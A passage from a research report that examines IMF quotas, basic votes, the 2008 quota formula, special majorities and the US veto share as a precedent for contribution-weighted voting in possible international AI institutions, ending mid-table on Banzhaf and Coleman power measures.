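# IMF quotas and voting power as a precedent for contribution-weighted voting in AI institutions

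## What the IMF is and how its members vote

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund) is an organisation of 191 countries that lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member holds votes roughly in proportion to the money it has committed, a rule known as contribution-weighted voting. Some proposals for an international institution to develop advanced AI jointly, or to govern its development and use, would count votes the same way. The Fund offers some eighty years of evidence on whether states with small shares would accept this rule if they pooled AI development, including the conduct of members whose economies have outgrown their votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by a research group, suggests that weighted voting makes powerful states easier to recruit but leaves weaker ones more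 exposed to exploitation. The survey tentatively judges the rule workable among Western allies, but allows that states may accept it only where members contribute substantial sums, as they probably would in a joint AI project.

### Origins and lending

Delegates to a United Nations conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, adopted the IMF's charter, the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, on 22 July 1944. A schedule to the Articles gave each country a quota, the sum it would commit. The United States had $2,750 million, about 31 percent of the $8.8 billion listed. Britain had $1,300 million, the Soviet Union $1,200 million, China $550 million and India $400 million, while Liberia and Panama had $0.5 million each. The Articles could take effect only once governments with 65 percent of those quotas had signed, so larger contributors had more say even in whether the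 Fund came into being. Such weighting was unusual among international organisations. According to Forethought, most of the United Nations system adopted majority voting, and only about a fifth of intergovernmental bodies in the post-war period weighted their votes.

The Fund lends to members with balance of payments problems, meaning trouble paying for imports or servicing foreign debt. It pays out in instalments, after checking that the borrower has carried out agreed reforms, according to *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. The Fund also monitors members' economic policies, trains their officials, and offers cheaper loans to the poorest countries through separately funded trusts.

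The IMF states quotas and loans in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), its unit of account, whose value follows a basket of five currencies. At the end of January 2026, one SDR was worth about $1.38. Members then owed the Fund's main lending account SDR 90.2 billion, or $124.6 billion, according to the quarterly accounts of the IMF (2026). Argentina owed 46 percent of this, and Ukraine, Ecuador, Pakistan and Egypt together owed another third. Some members arrange credit as insurance without drawing on it. Chile, for example, had a credit line of SDR 10.5 billion and owed nothing.

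### Two boards and 25 constituencies

The Board of Governors holds all the Fund's powers. Each member appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors normally meet once a year. They delegate most business to the Executive Board, whose 25 directors usually meet several times a week, with the Managing Director as chair. Member countries elect all 25 directors, alone or in groups called constituencies. A director elected by a constituency casts all its members' votes as a block.

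On 30 April 2025, seven IMF members each had a director to themselves: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia, according to the table of voting power published with the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025), part of its annual report. The number of votes a member holds does not fully explain this list, since Saudi Arabia had its own director with 101,378 votes, while India, with 132,596, shared one with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka.

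Constituencies matter a good deal to small countries. Tuvalu, a Pacific state with 1,477 votes, belonged to a group of 15 countries whose director cast 190,379 votes, about four-fifths of them from Korea and Australia. If Tuvalu disagreed with the director, it could only argue inside the group, because it could not cast its own votes separately. The member with the most votes in a group does not always provide the director. The United Arab Emirates had the most votes in its 12-country Arab constituency, but no Emirati was elected executive director until October 2026, as reported in The National's *UAE's Ali Alhosani becomes first Emirati to be elected executive director* (2026).

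The number of directors can change without any change in the votes. The Board had 24 seats until 2024, when governors added a 25th for Sub-Saharan Africa to improve the region's voice, according to Business Today's *IMF Expands Executive Board to 25*. This gave the region's 45 members three directors, but according to the 2025 table, those three together cast 4.6 percent of all votes, less than Germany's director alone.

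### What a quota determines

A member's quota determines how much it must pay the IMF. The member pays up to a quarter in SDRs or widely accepted currencies such as the dollar or the euro, and the rest in its own currency (Beijing Review, 2010). Members originally paid the first part in gold. Under the 1944 text in the U.S. Statutes at Large, that part was a quarter of the country's quota or a tenth of its official holdings of gold and dollars, whichever was smaller.

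The payment is closer to a deposit than to a fee. In the January 2026 accounts, Andorra's quota was SDR 82.5 million. The Fund held SDR 61.9 million, or 75 percent of the quota, in Andorra's currency, and Andorra had a claim on the Fund for the other SDR 20.6 million. Members earn interest on such claims once the Fund puts their money to use. The rate averaged 2.84 percent in the nine months to January 2026, while the basic rate for borrowers averaged 3.44 percent. A government that subscribes to the Fund therefore exchanges one asset for another, at least as long as borrowers repay.

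Quotas also supply most of a member's votes, by the count below, and guide how much it may borrow. The link to borrowing is loose for the largest loans. In January 2026, Argentina owed the IMF 1,311 percent of its quota. Quotas also set each member's share when the Fund creates SDRs, a reserve asset that it distributes to all members and that they can exchange for usable currency. The largest distribution, in August 2021, was SDR 456.5 billion, according to the *Resources* chapter of the IMF's 2025 annual report. That was about 96 percent of total quotas, which works out to roughly SDR 80 billion for the United States and SDR 2.4 million for Tuvalu.

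In April 2026 the IMF (2026) restated these roles in a set of principles for future reform. Quotas are hard to negotiate because each one serves all these roles at once. A country that wants more votes must commit more money, and it also gains room to borrow and a larger share of any new SDRs. Other members may want the money but object to the country gaining votes. A formula based mainly on the size of each member's economy guides quotas, but members negotiate the final figures. Article III of the charter, in the text published by Justice Canada, requires the governors to hold a General Review of Quotas at least every five years.

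### Counting the votes

Each member receives one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes. Under the rule printed in the Irish Statute Book, basic votes make up 5.502 percent of all members' total voting power and are divided equally among them, with no fractional votes.

The number of basic votes therefore depends on the size of the Fund. Quotas totalled SDR 476,372 million at the end of April 2025, and still did in January 2026. The calculation runs as follows:

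- Dividing total quotas by SDR 100,000 gives 4,763,720 quota-based votes.
- Those make up the remaining 94.498 percent of all votes, so the total is 4,763,720 ÷ 0.94498, or about 5,041,080.
- Basic votes are 5.502 percent of that, about 277,360.
- Divided among 191 members, this comes to 1,452 each after dropping the fraction.

With the rounding, the exact total is 5,041,052 votes, which matches the IMF table. The largest and smallest quotas then give these results:

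| Member | Quota (SDR million) | Quota-based votes | Basic votes | Total votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Tuvalu | 2.5 | 25 | 1,452 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

Basic votes make up more than 98 percent of Tuvalu's votes and a negligible share of the United States'. Because of them, the United States has only about 563 times as many votes as Tuvalu, even though its quota is some 33,000 times as large. Tuvalu still holds only three of every ten thousand votes in the IMF.

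Many published accounts still list 250 basic votes for each member, which was the earlier rule. A Parliament of Australia document shows the old and new wording side by side. Because the number was fixed, every general increase in quotas added quota-based votes but no basic votes, so the basic votes' share of the total shrank. On today's quotas, 250 basic votes per member would amount to about 1 percent of the total. Tuvalu would have 275 votes, and the United States would hold about 17.25 percent of the total instead of 16.49 percent.

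Members agreed in 2008 to replace the fixed number of basic votes with a percentage of total votes. The IMF said in its report on the reform that one aim was to strengthen the voice of low-income countries, which it both advises and lends to. The change has since protected the smallest members from dilution, as designed, though their share of the vote remains very small. In 2012, by the IMF's count, Tuvalu had 755 votes, or 0.03 percent of the total. Total quotas later doubled and Tuvalu's votes rose to 1,477, but its share stayed at about 0.03 percent.

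Most borrowers also have little voting power. The five countries with the largest debts to the IMF in January 2026 owed 80 percent of its outstanding credit, but together they hold 2.1 percent of the votes. Governments that rarely need a loan have far more say over the conditions borrowers must meet. Lenders would normally want this arrangement, but it is a standing grievance among developing countries, which complain, in Forethought's summary, that loan conditions are too restrictive.

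### Majorities, and how seldom anyone votes

Most IMF decisions fall under one of three voting thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service, a simple majority typically applies to the approval of individual loan programmes. The IMF (2016) lists the financial decisions that need a larger majority, along with the relevant Articles.

| Majority required | Measured against | Example |
|---|---|---|
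| Simple (more than half) | Votes cast | Approving a loan to a member |
| 70 percent | Total voting power | Setting the rate of charge, the interest that borrowers pay |
| 85 percent | Total voting power | Enlarging the Executive Board to 25 directors in 2024 |

The difference shown in the middle column affects how abstentions count. When a decision needs half of the votes cast, a member that abstains is not counted. When it needs 70 or 85 percent of total voting power, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The 70 percent threshold covers matters that affect every borrower's costs, such as the margin on IMF loans, which the Executive Board cut from 1 percentage point to 0.6 in October 2024. The 85 percent threshold covers changes to the institution and its largest assets, including any change in quotas, new allocations of SDRs and sales of gold. The United States has more than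 15 percent of total voting power, so it can block any of these alone.

Two decisions require the support of a minimum number of members as well as 85 percent of the votes. Expelling a member takes a majority of the governors, and amending the Fund's charter takes three-fifths of the members. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that an amendment changing the Executive Board needed acceptance by at least 113 of the 189 members at the time, and that 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted it by 21 January 2016. Tuvalu counts as much as the United States toward the required number of members, so 77 small countries acting together could block an amendment that every large country wanted. But small countries cannot pass anything by number alone, because both decisions also require 85 percent of the votes.

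The Executive Board tries to reach consensus and, as Forethought notes, rarely takes a formal vote. It approves some proposals without discussing them. In July 2024, for example, it renewed a set of credit lines from 40 lenders on a "lapse-of-time basis", the IMF's term for a procedure in which a proposal passes if no director objects by a deadline.

The weights influence decisions even when directors don't formally vote. Every director knows how a vote would go, so one who sees an opposing majority forming has reason to accept a concession rather than a recorded defeat. The weights can also decide a question without a ballot. In April 2026, the IMF welcomed Venezuela back because members with a majority of the voting power had established relations with the country.

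Older and less certain evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1980, the legal scholar Stephen Zamora found that the agencies with weighted votes were the least democratic and yet worked with the highest degree of consensus. He attributed this partly to narrow tasks and objective criteria, which leave members less to fight about. His article is not quantitative and predates most of the growth of the large emerging economies. Consensus among unequal members is also hard to interpret, because a small shareholder that stays silent may agree with the proposal or may just know that it would be outvoted.

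## How closely votes follow financial contributions

Once members have settled their quotas, those quotas determine their votes almost automatically. The United States holds 17.4 percent of quotas and 16.5 percent of votes, and basic votes account for the difference. Namibia, a much smaller member, has 0.04 percent of quotas and 0.07 percent of votes, according to *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report on quota reform (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025).

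The quotas themselves are tied much less closely to how much money members offer. A formula calculates each member's quota share from economic statistics, and governments then negotiate the actual shares. A country that wants more votes cannot simply offer more money, because the other members decide how much it may subscribe.

The Fund's founders wanted votes to depend on more than money. Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official behind the American plan for the Fund, believed that the major creditors should have financial control. But he also insisted that the many small, mostly poor members have at least 10 percent of the votes, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). Basic votes made up 11.3 percent of the total when the Fund began, about twice their share today.

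### The 2008 formula

Until 2008 the IMF ran five formulas side by side. Members then replaced them with a single one, which the IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) sets out:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is a member's share of the world total, so a country with a tenth of world GDP has a GDP value of 0.10. The IMF raises the weighted sum of these values to the power 0.95, then rescales the results so that all members' calculated quota shares add up to 100 percent.

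The GDP figure in the IMF's quota formula is a three-year average, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP). PPP corrects for price differences between countries. Rents and haircuts cost less in poor countries, so market rates understate how much those countries produce. Colodenco and colleagues count 142 of 190 members whose GDP is larger at PPP than at market rates. According to Tran's *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* (2024), emerging and developing countries account for 42.7 percent of the world economy at market rates and 58.9 percent at PPP. Tran, a former deputy director at the Fund, doubts that PPP is the right measure, since countries trade and lend to one another at market rates.

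The IMF justified blending GDP at market exchange rates with GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) on the grounds that quotas serve different purposes. It held that market rates matter most for its lending, while PPP better reflects the volume of goods and services behind its other work. Members disagreed so sharply over PPP and the formula's exponent that the Executive Board decided to keep both for 20 years and then review them. Changes in the statistics alone can also shift calculated quota shares. New PPP estimates released in 2014 raised the calculated share of emerging and developing countries by 1.0 percentage point, according to the IMF's *Quota Formula* (2014).

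Openness is the sum of a country's current receipts and payments, which cover trade in goods and services, income and transfers, averaged over five years. It favours rich trading economies. Ten countries account for 54 percent of the world total, and all but China are high-income. Because openness measures gross flows, a car part that crosses three borders before final assembly counts each time. Trade between countries that share the euro also counts. Critics think this inflates Europe's share, while defenders say such trade shows how integrated a country is with others.

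The results can look odd. Switzerland, Singapore, Luxembourg and Ireland are among the seven members whose actual shares fall furthest below their calculated shares. Luxembourg's shortfall is 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for Bangladesh, which has more than 200 times as many people.

Variability measures how far a country's current receipts and net capital flows swing around their three-year trend over 13 years. It is meant to capture how likely a member is to need a loan. *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note from Brazil's G20 presidency, presents critics' case that variability does this poorly, largely duplicates openness, and mostly helps small and medium-sized advanced economies. Some poorer regions also benefit. Variability supplies 21 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's calculated share before compression, though its weight in the formula is only 15 percent. A 2013 review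 found considerable support for dropping the variable, but members could not agree on where its weight should go.

The last 5 percent of the formula depends on official reserves of foreign currency, gold and SDRs. In the 2021 data that Tran uses, China held 28.1 percent of the world total and the United States 1.2 percent. Reserves therefore added about 1.4 percentage points to China's calculated share before compression, and less than 0.1 to that of the United States. Tran objects that the United States hardly needs reserves, because it issues the currency that other countries hold as reserves. The IMF staff paper *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001) had suggested dropping reserves from the formula, on the grounds that they were no longer a good indicator of a country's ability to pay or its need to borrow.

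Only GDP and reserves, which together carry 55 percent of the weight, are meant to measure a member's ability to pay. Openness is meant to measure its stake in the world economy. Variability gives a larger share, and so more votes, to countries that seem more likely to borrow. This makes some sense because quotas also guide how much members can borrow, but it makes even the calculated shares a loose measure of what each member could contribute.

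### What the exponent does

The exponent of 0.95 narrows the gap between large and small members. In an imaginary fund with 171 members, one has 20 percent of the weighted sum, 70 have 1 percent each, and 100 have 0.1 percent each.

| Member | Share before compression | Raised to the power 0.95 | Share after rescaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The largest member | 20% | 0.21676 | 17.49% |
| Each of 70 middling members | 1% | 0.01259 | 1.02% |
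| Each of 100 small members | 0.1% | 0.00141 | 0.114% |

The compressed figures for all 171 members add up to 1.2393, and dividing each figure by that total gives the last column. The largest member loses about an eighth of its share, while each of the smallest gains about a seventh. The ratio of the largest share to the smallest falls from 200 to 153, and no member's rank changes. The exponent is necessary because multiplying every share by 0.95 would cut them all in the same proportion, and the rescaling would undo the cut.

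A lower exponent would compress the shares further. According to G20 Brazil, this would help every member whose quota share is below an equal share of 1/191, or 0.52 percent. Most developing countries are in that group, but the present exponent was a delicate compromise and few members want to renegotiate it.

### Calculated and actual shares

Colodenco and colleagues compared calculated and actual shares using the IMF's 2024 data, which run to 2022. The IMF (2025) has since extended the database to 2023. In the table, a positive gap means a member holds a smaller share than the formula implies. For India, France and Bangladesh, the calculated share is the actual share plus the gap that Colodenco and colleagues report.

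| Member | Calculated quota share (%) | Actual quota share (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 14.78 | 17.43 | −2.65 |
| China | 14.61 | 6.40 | +8.21 |
| Japan | 4.34 | 6.47 | −2.13 |
| India | 3.64 | 2.75 | +0.89 |
| France | 2.93 | 4.23 | −1.30 |
| Bangladesh | 0.46 | 0.22 | +0.24 |
| The 48 poorest members together | 2.85 | 3.44 | −0.59 |

China's shortfall from its calculated share is more than nine times India's, which is the next largest. Most members are close to their calculated shares in absolute terms, with 142 of 190 within 0.1 percentage points. However, many of those members hold less than 0.1 percent, so even a small absolute gap can be large relative to their share.

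Applying the formula would mainly move votes to China, rather than from rich countries to poor ones generally. The poorest members would lose votes because they hold more than the formula would give them. Emerging and developing countries other than China would together lose 0.25 percentage points. Among them, Latin America and the Caribbean would lose 1.46 points and sub-Saharan Africa 0.80, while the rest of developing Asia would gain 2.47.

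Whether a country is over-represented also depends on the measure used. The United States is over-represented by the quota formula but under-represented by economic size alone. Tran puts its share of world output at about 21 percent on the blended measure of GDP and 24.4 percent at market rates. Japan looks over-represented by both measures. It has about 3.5 percent of world output at PPP and 6.14 percent of the votes, slightly more than China has.

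### Why the gaps persist

The IMF cannot reduce a member's quota without that member's agreement, so shares change only when total quotas grow and some members' quotas grow faster than others'. Suppose total quotas grow by a fraction g, and members distribute a fraction f of the increase according to calculated shares and the rest in proportion to existing quotas. The gap between each member's actual and calculated share then shrinks by a fraction f × g/(1 + g).

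That expression explains much of why the gaps close slowly. If members raised quotas by 50 percent and distributed the whole increase by the formula, each gap would close by only a third. On the figures above, China's share would rise from 6.4 to 9.1 percent and the United States' share would fall from 17.4 to 16.5 percent. Members did agree on a 50 percent increase in 2023, but they chose to distribute all of it in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves every gap unchanged.

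In past reviews, about 70 percent of new quotas went to members in proportion to the quotas they already held, according to Colodenco and colleagues. In the Eleventh General Review, which ended in the late 1990s, quotas rose by 45 percent, and members distributed a quarter of the increase according to calculated quotas, the amounts produced by the IMF's formula. The formula therefore determined less than 8 percent of total quotas after the increase.

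Any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, so in practice some over-represented members must vote to reduce their own shares. G20 Brazil regards this as the fundamental obstacle and complains that governments treat quota reform as zero-sum, when a more representative Fund would benefit them all. But shares do add up to 100 percent, and a government that accepts a smaller one gives up something definite for a general gain in legitimacy.

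The countries that could gain votes are also divided. Reza Baqir, a former governor of Pakistan's central bank, argued in GlobalCapital's *West keeping grip on IMF risks global ‘fragmentation’* that one large emerging market would gain far more than the rest, which weakens the others' incentive to unite. The regional figures support his argument, since many of the governments that complain about the distribution of votes would lose some if the IMF applied its formula in full.

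Members also disagree about what a quota share is for. Some see a larger share as a reward for the right sort of contribution to the international community, according to the Bretton Woods Committee, a group that supports the international financial institutions. Others believe that withholding a fair share discourages countries from contributing at all. Better statistics would not settle that dispute. Domestic politics may also play a part. Blomberg and Broz (2014) examined actual quotas over time and found that they rise with inequality, though less so under right-wing governments. This association does not establish a cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that quotas simply reflect economic size.

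### Why members cannot buy votes

A member's voting power in the IMF reflects the rank that members have agreed it should have as much as its money. Votes depend on the size of a member's subscription, which the other members set. A member can raise its quota only if governors with 85 percent of the votes agree, whereas a shareholder in a listed company can buy more shares from anyone willing to sell. China has more than a quarter of the world's official reserves and could easily pay for a larger quota, but it has no right to one.

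A member can also turn down votes that the formula would support. In 2008 the new formula gave the United States a calculated share of 19.0 percent, above the 17.7 percent it held after that year's reform. The United States accepted only the increase it needed to preserve its existing voting share. Germany, Italy, Japan, Ireland and Luxembourg also gave up part of the increases open to them, so that more could go to emerging economies. This restraint was a diplomatic concession, whereas under a rule that sold votes at a fixed price it would only have saved these governments money.

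From the start, negotiators settled countries' rank before calculating their quotas. On 9 October 1943, nine months before the Bretton Woods conference, American and British experts agreed on what a quota formula should produce. According to the State Department's *Text of the Agreed Minutes*, it had to yield at most $3 billion for the United States and about $1.3 billion for Britain. The experts also set aside 10 percent of total quotas for "equitable adjustment". In 1944, Britain's quota was exactly $1.3 billion, and the American quota was slightly below $3 billion.

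Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised the formula, described the work in *The Bretton Woods Debates*, a memoir that Princeton University published in 1994. He recalled that White gave him the ranking in advance, with the United States first, followed by Britain, the Soviet Union and China, and that he then tried different weights until he found a formula that produced it. The quotas adopted in 1944 follow that order. The minutes of 1943 support his account, which would be weak evidence alone because he wrote it fifty years after the event.

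The formula combined national income, reserves, imports and the variability of exports, then scaled up the result for countries whose exports were large relative to their income. IMF staff acknowledged in 2001 that the choice of variables and weights "reflected preconceived notions" about the size of the Fund and of its members' economies. They added that negotiators had adjusted the results for non-economic reasons to win wide support.

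Later formulas came about in a similar way. In the early 1960s the Fund halved the original coefficients to bring the total of calculated quotas closer to the actual total. It also added four formulas, partly to raise the quotas of small commodity exporters. It applied each of the five formulas to two sets of data, which gave it ten calculations to choose from. When the staff tested new formulas in 2001, they began with weights that reproduced the existing quotas of broad groups of countries, and called this a neutral assumption.

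Reformers work under the same constraint. Colodenco and colleagues judged possible replacements for the 2008 formula partly by whether the United States and the euro area would keep enough votes to block major decisions and whether China would stay below that level. They were open about this test, and a proposal that failed it would have little chance of adoption. Even so, they chose the acceptable results before the weights, much as Mikesell did.

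The founders allowed one closer link between votes and money lent. The minutes of 1943 provided that creditor countries would gain votes and debtors would lose them when the Fund voted on certain requests for foreign exchange. The Articles of Agreement kept a narrow version of this rule, which applies to a few decisions about members' access to the Fund's money but not to votes on quotas or on amending the Articles.

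### Loans that earn no votes

Members also lend to the Fund outside their quotas. Under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), some 40 lenders provide standing credit lines that the Fund can draw on when quotas run short. As a further backstop, the Fund negotiates bilateral loans with individual governments and central banks. Neither kind of lending adds votes on the Board of Governors or the Executive Board. NAB lenders do vote on whether the Fund may activate the arrangement, with votes weighted by the size of their credit lines.

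These loans became important after 2008. Early that year, members had agreed that the Fund needed no increase in quotas. When the financial crisis broke, its management campaigned to raise $250 billion in five-year loans from members, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). Loans were quicker to arrange than a quota increase and did not change any member's voting share.

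Resources from outside the quotas began as a stopgap but grew to rival them. When the Fund had 190 members, the Congressional Research Service counted $687 billion in quotas and $708 billion in other pledged or committed resources, so about half the money that members had put at the Fund's disposal carried no votes. By contrast, the Fund's general resources rose from SDR 46 billion to SDR 99 billion between the end of 1978 and 1989, almost entirely through quotas, according to the IMF's official history.

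IMF votes do not follow contributions in the broad sense that includes loans, since the largest lenders gained no votes by lending. Japan has pledged more than the United States through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), yet it has little more than a third as many votes.

Some members have proposed counting such contributions in the quota formula, along with money for the Fund's low-income lending trusts and for training officials. IMF staff worked through the technical issues, but several members strongly opposed the idea, according to G20 Brazil. Their resistance is understandable, because counting loans would favour countries with money to spare, and a lender could let its loan lapse after securing the votes. Members have been more willing to make one-off allowances for exceptionally large contributors, though they have not reached a consensus.

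The quota increase agreed in 2023 shows how little voting power countries gain by lending to the Fund. It would replace some of the borrowed money with quotas and leave the Fund's lending capacity unchanged. Because the new quotas follow existing shares, a country that has lent heavily would gain no more voting weight than one that has lent nothing. The increase and the matching cut in the NAB both await members' consent, and the Executive Board has moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

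### Does the formula restrain the bargaining?

Defenders of the system can reply that a formula anchored in economic size limits what governments can ask for, even when they negotiate the final figures. The shares agreed in 2010, at the last realignment, support them. The IMF's 2014 paper allows a comparison with the calculated shares on the data available at the time:

| Member | Calculated quota share at the 2010 review (%) | Actual quota share agreed in 2010 (%) |
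|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| China | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| France | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| India | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Belgium | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Low-income members together | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The shares agreed in 2010 were fairly close to the formula's figures. Belgium, which had held 1.9 percent, gave up nearly a third of its share to match the formula. India received more than its calculated share, and low-income members received much more than theirs, because the negotiators had agreed to protect the poorest members. China received 1.5 percentage points less than its calculated share. That calculated share has since risen by 6.7 points while its actual share has not changed, so most of its present gap comes from missed realignments and only a small part from the 2010 agreement.

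The formula alone did not produce that outcome. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised to shift at least 5 percent of quota shares to under-represented dynamic economies, using the 2008 formula as the basis. Bryant (2016) saw no straightforward way to do this. The formula called for a large increase for China and smaller ones for countries such as Mexico, Brazil and Turkey, but it implied cuts for others, including India, whose calculated share on the data used in 2008 was 2.0 percent, less than the 2.4 percent it already held. Members distributed 60 percent of the 2010 increase by the formula and the rest mostly by GDP. They departed from the formula only two years after adopting it, but mainly to use another measure of economic size, so the defenders' argument still holds in part.

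Governments also cannot control what shares a formula will produce once they have agreed to it. Under the 2008 formula, the calculated share of the United States has fallen from 19.0 percent to 14.8 percent. *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* (Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques) calculates that applying the formula in full today would give the United States 13.99 percent of the votes and China 13.84 percent. China can therefore cite a formula that the United States approved to support its claim to a larger share. But a gap between calculated and actual shares, however wide, does not automatically change the actual ones. Members can complete a General Review of Quotas without changing any quotas, as they did in 2019.

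## The United States' veto share

Some IMF decisions require 85 percent of the votes, so a member with more than 15 percent can block them alone. The United States has such a veto share, with 16.49 percent of the votes, and no other member has even half that much.

### Voting weight and voting power

A member's voting weight is its share of the votes, while its voting power is its ability to change an outcome. The two can differ widely, although IMF documents use "voting power" to mean the number of votes a member holds. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, gives the example of Luxembourg, whose single vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community could never change a result before 1973. A decision needed 12 votes, and the other five members had two or four each, so their votes in favor always added up to an even number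 and could never total 11.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the coalitions, or possible groups of yes voters, in which that member is decisive. A coalition wins if its combined weight reaches the threshold, and a member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

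An imaginary institution has seven members, with voting weights of 17, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 and 13 percent. Under a simple majority, any four members can win, because even the four smallest have 55 percent. No three can win, because even the three largest have only 45 percent. All seven members therefore have equal power, despite their different weights.

When a decision requires 85 percent of the vote, only seven coalitions can win: the full membership and the six coalitions that leave out one of the smaller members. The largest member is decisive in all seven because the others together hold only 83 percent. Each smaller member is decisive in five, since one of the seven already excludes it and the full membership can win without it.

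| | Simple majority | 85 percent majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winning coalitions, out of 128 | 64 | 7 |
| Coalitions in which the largest member is decisive | 20 | 7 |
| Coalitions in which each other member is decisive | 20 | 5 |
| Banzhaf index of the largest member | 14.3% | 18.9% |
| Banzhaf index of each other member | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The largest member has the same weight in both columns, so its veto depends on the threshold as well as its weight. No member could block a decision alone at a threshold of 80 percent, but every member could at 88 percent. China has a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank for the same reason, and some proposals for AI bodies would create vetoes in the same way.

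The higher threshold also makes it harder for the largest member to pass a proposal. Under a simple majority it needs any three partners, but at 85 percent it needs at least five of the other six members.

### What the United States and other groups can block

The United States can block changes to quotas and the charter, SDR allocations, gold sales, and some less familiar decisions listed in the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016). Members need 85 percent of the vote to change the period within which borrowers must repay or the principle for valuing the SDR, and to spend certain profits from gold on aid to developing members. They would also need it to bring back a general system of fixed exchange rates.

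Joseph Gold, then the Fund's general counsel, pointed out that other members could combine to do the same. As Gold (1976), in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*, explained of decisions on exchange arrangements, only the United States could obstruct them alone, but any group with more than 15 percent of the votes would be in a similar position. The vote counts in Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, give these totals for some possible groups:

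| Group | Share of votes | Can it block at 85 percent? |
|---|---:|---|
| Japan and China | 12.22% | No |
| Japan, China and Germany | 17.53% | Yes |
| Germany, France and the United Kingdom | 13.37% | No |
| Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy | 16.38% | Yes |
| The countries that use the euro | About 22% | Yes |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | 14.15% | No |
| The same five with Indonesia | 15.10% | Yes |

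No two members can block a decision unless one of them is the United States. Emerging and developing countries hold about 40 percent of the votes, more than enough to block one if they all agreed, but no single region among them has 15 percent. A blocking group also has to stay together, and supporters of a proposal can try to win over one of its members with a concession. The United States needs only its own government's agreement to block a decision.

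Governors of 175 of the 185 members, with 93 percent of the votes, approved the 2008 reform, according to the IMF (2008). Three members voted against it, two abstained and five did not vote. Together, these ten members had about 7 percent of the votes, less than half of what they needed to block the reform. If the United States had joined them, the reform would have failed.

### How the threshold rose from 80 to 85 percent

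The American plan of 1943 for the proposed Fund required a special majority of four-fifths of the votes for a few major decisions. The United States would have had a veto over these decisions because it would have held about a third of the votes. Britain preferred simple majorities for all decisions.

John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, warned the House of Lords in May 1943 that the American rule could also give small groups a veto. Gold-producing countries, for example, might stop the United States from changing the gold value of the dollar even when too much gold was flowing in. In a letter that July, which Leech quotes, Keynes added that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them, but the American view prevailed.

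According to Leech, the required majority rose from 80 to 85 percent in 1969 so that the United States could keep its veto while contributing less. Sources from the period suggest that the change came in two steps, and that the first was meant to give Europe a veto.

In March 1968, finance ministers and central bank governors from ten rich countries met in Stockholm to settle the design of the SDR. Time reported that they accepted a French demand to give the European Common Market a veto over major IMF decisions, a power that only the United States then had. The United States had earlier objected. The Common Market's six members stood to receive 18 percent of new SDRs, which the Fund distributes in proportion to quotas. They therefore fell short of the 20 percent needed to block a decision under the four-fifths rule, but could block one under an 85 percent rule. The United States, with almost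 25 percent of quotas, had a veto under either rule. The resulting amendment took effect on 28 July 1969, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conference.

By 1976, members had agreed on a quota increase that would double the share of the oil-exporting countries from 5 to 10 percent. According to the U.S. Senate's *Amendments of the Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1976), it would also reduce the United States' share of the votes from 20.75 to 19.96 percent. Under a four-fifths rule, the United States would have lost its veto by a few hundredths of a percentage point, so it needed a higher threshold to keep it.

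A second amendment, which the governors approved on 30 April 1976, raised the majority for important decisions from 80 to 85 percent. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that the United States would keep its veto even if its relative share shifted further. This amendment needed only 80 percent of the votes to be accepted, while the charter now requires 85 percent for any amendment. Leech's explanation therefore fits 1976 better than 1969.

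The higher threshold made it easier for the United States to give up votes. Its share has fallen by about three and a half percentage points since the 1976 agreement, and it has kept its veto. A further fall of one and a half points would end the veto.

### What the power indices show

Leech calculated the Banzhaf index for the Board of Governors using the voting weights of 1999, when the United States held 17.55 percent of the votes. For decisions by simple majority, he put its power at 25.4 percent, about 45 percent more than its share of the votes. Japan, with 6.3 percent of the votes, had 5.55 percent of the power. When many small members vote independently, their votes tend to cancel out, so the largest member often decides the outcome.

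At 85 percent, the index fell to 3.57 percent for both the United States and Japan, even though only the United States could block a decision alone. The index shows how members share the available power, but not how much power there is. Leech therefore added three measures devised by the sociologist James Coleman:

- **Power to act** is the share of all possible coalitions that win.
- **Power to prevent** is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without a given member.
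- **Power to initiate** is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined them.

| Majority required | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
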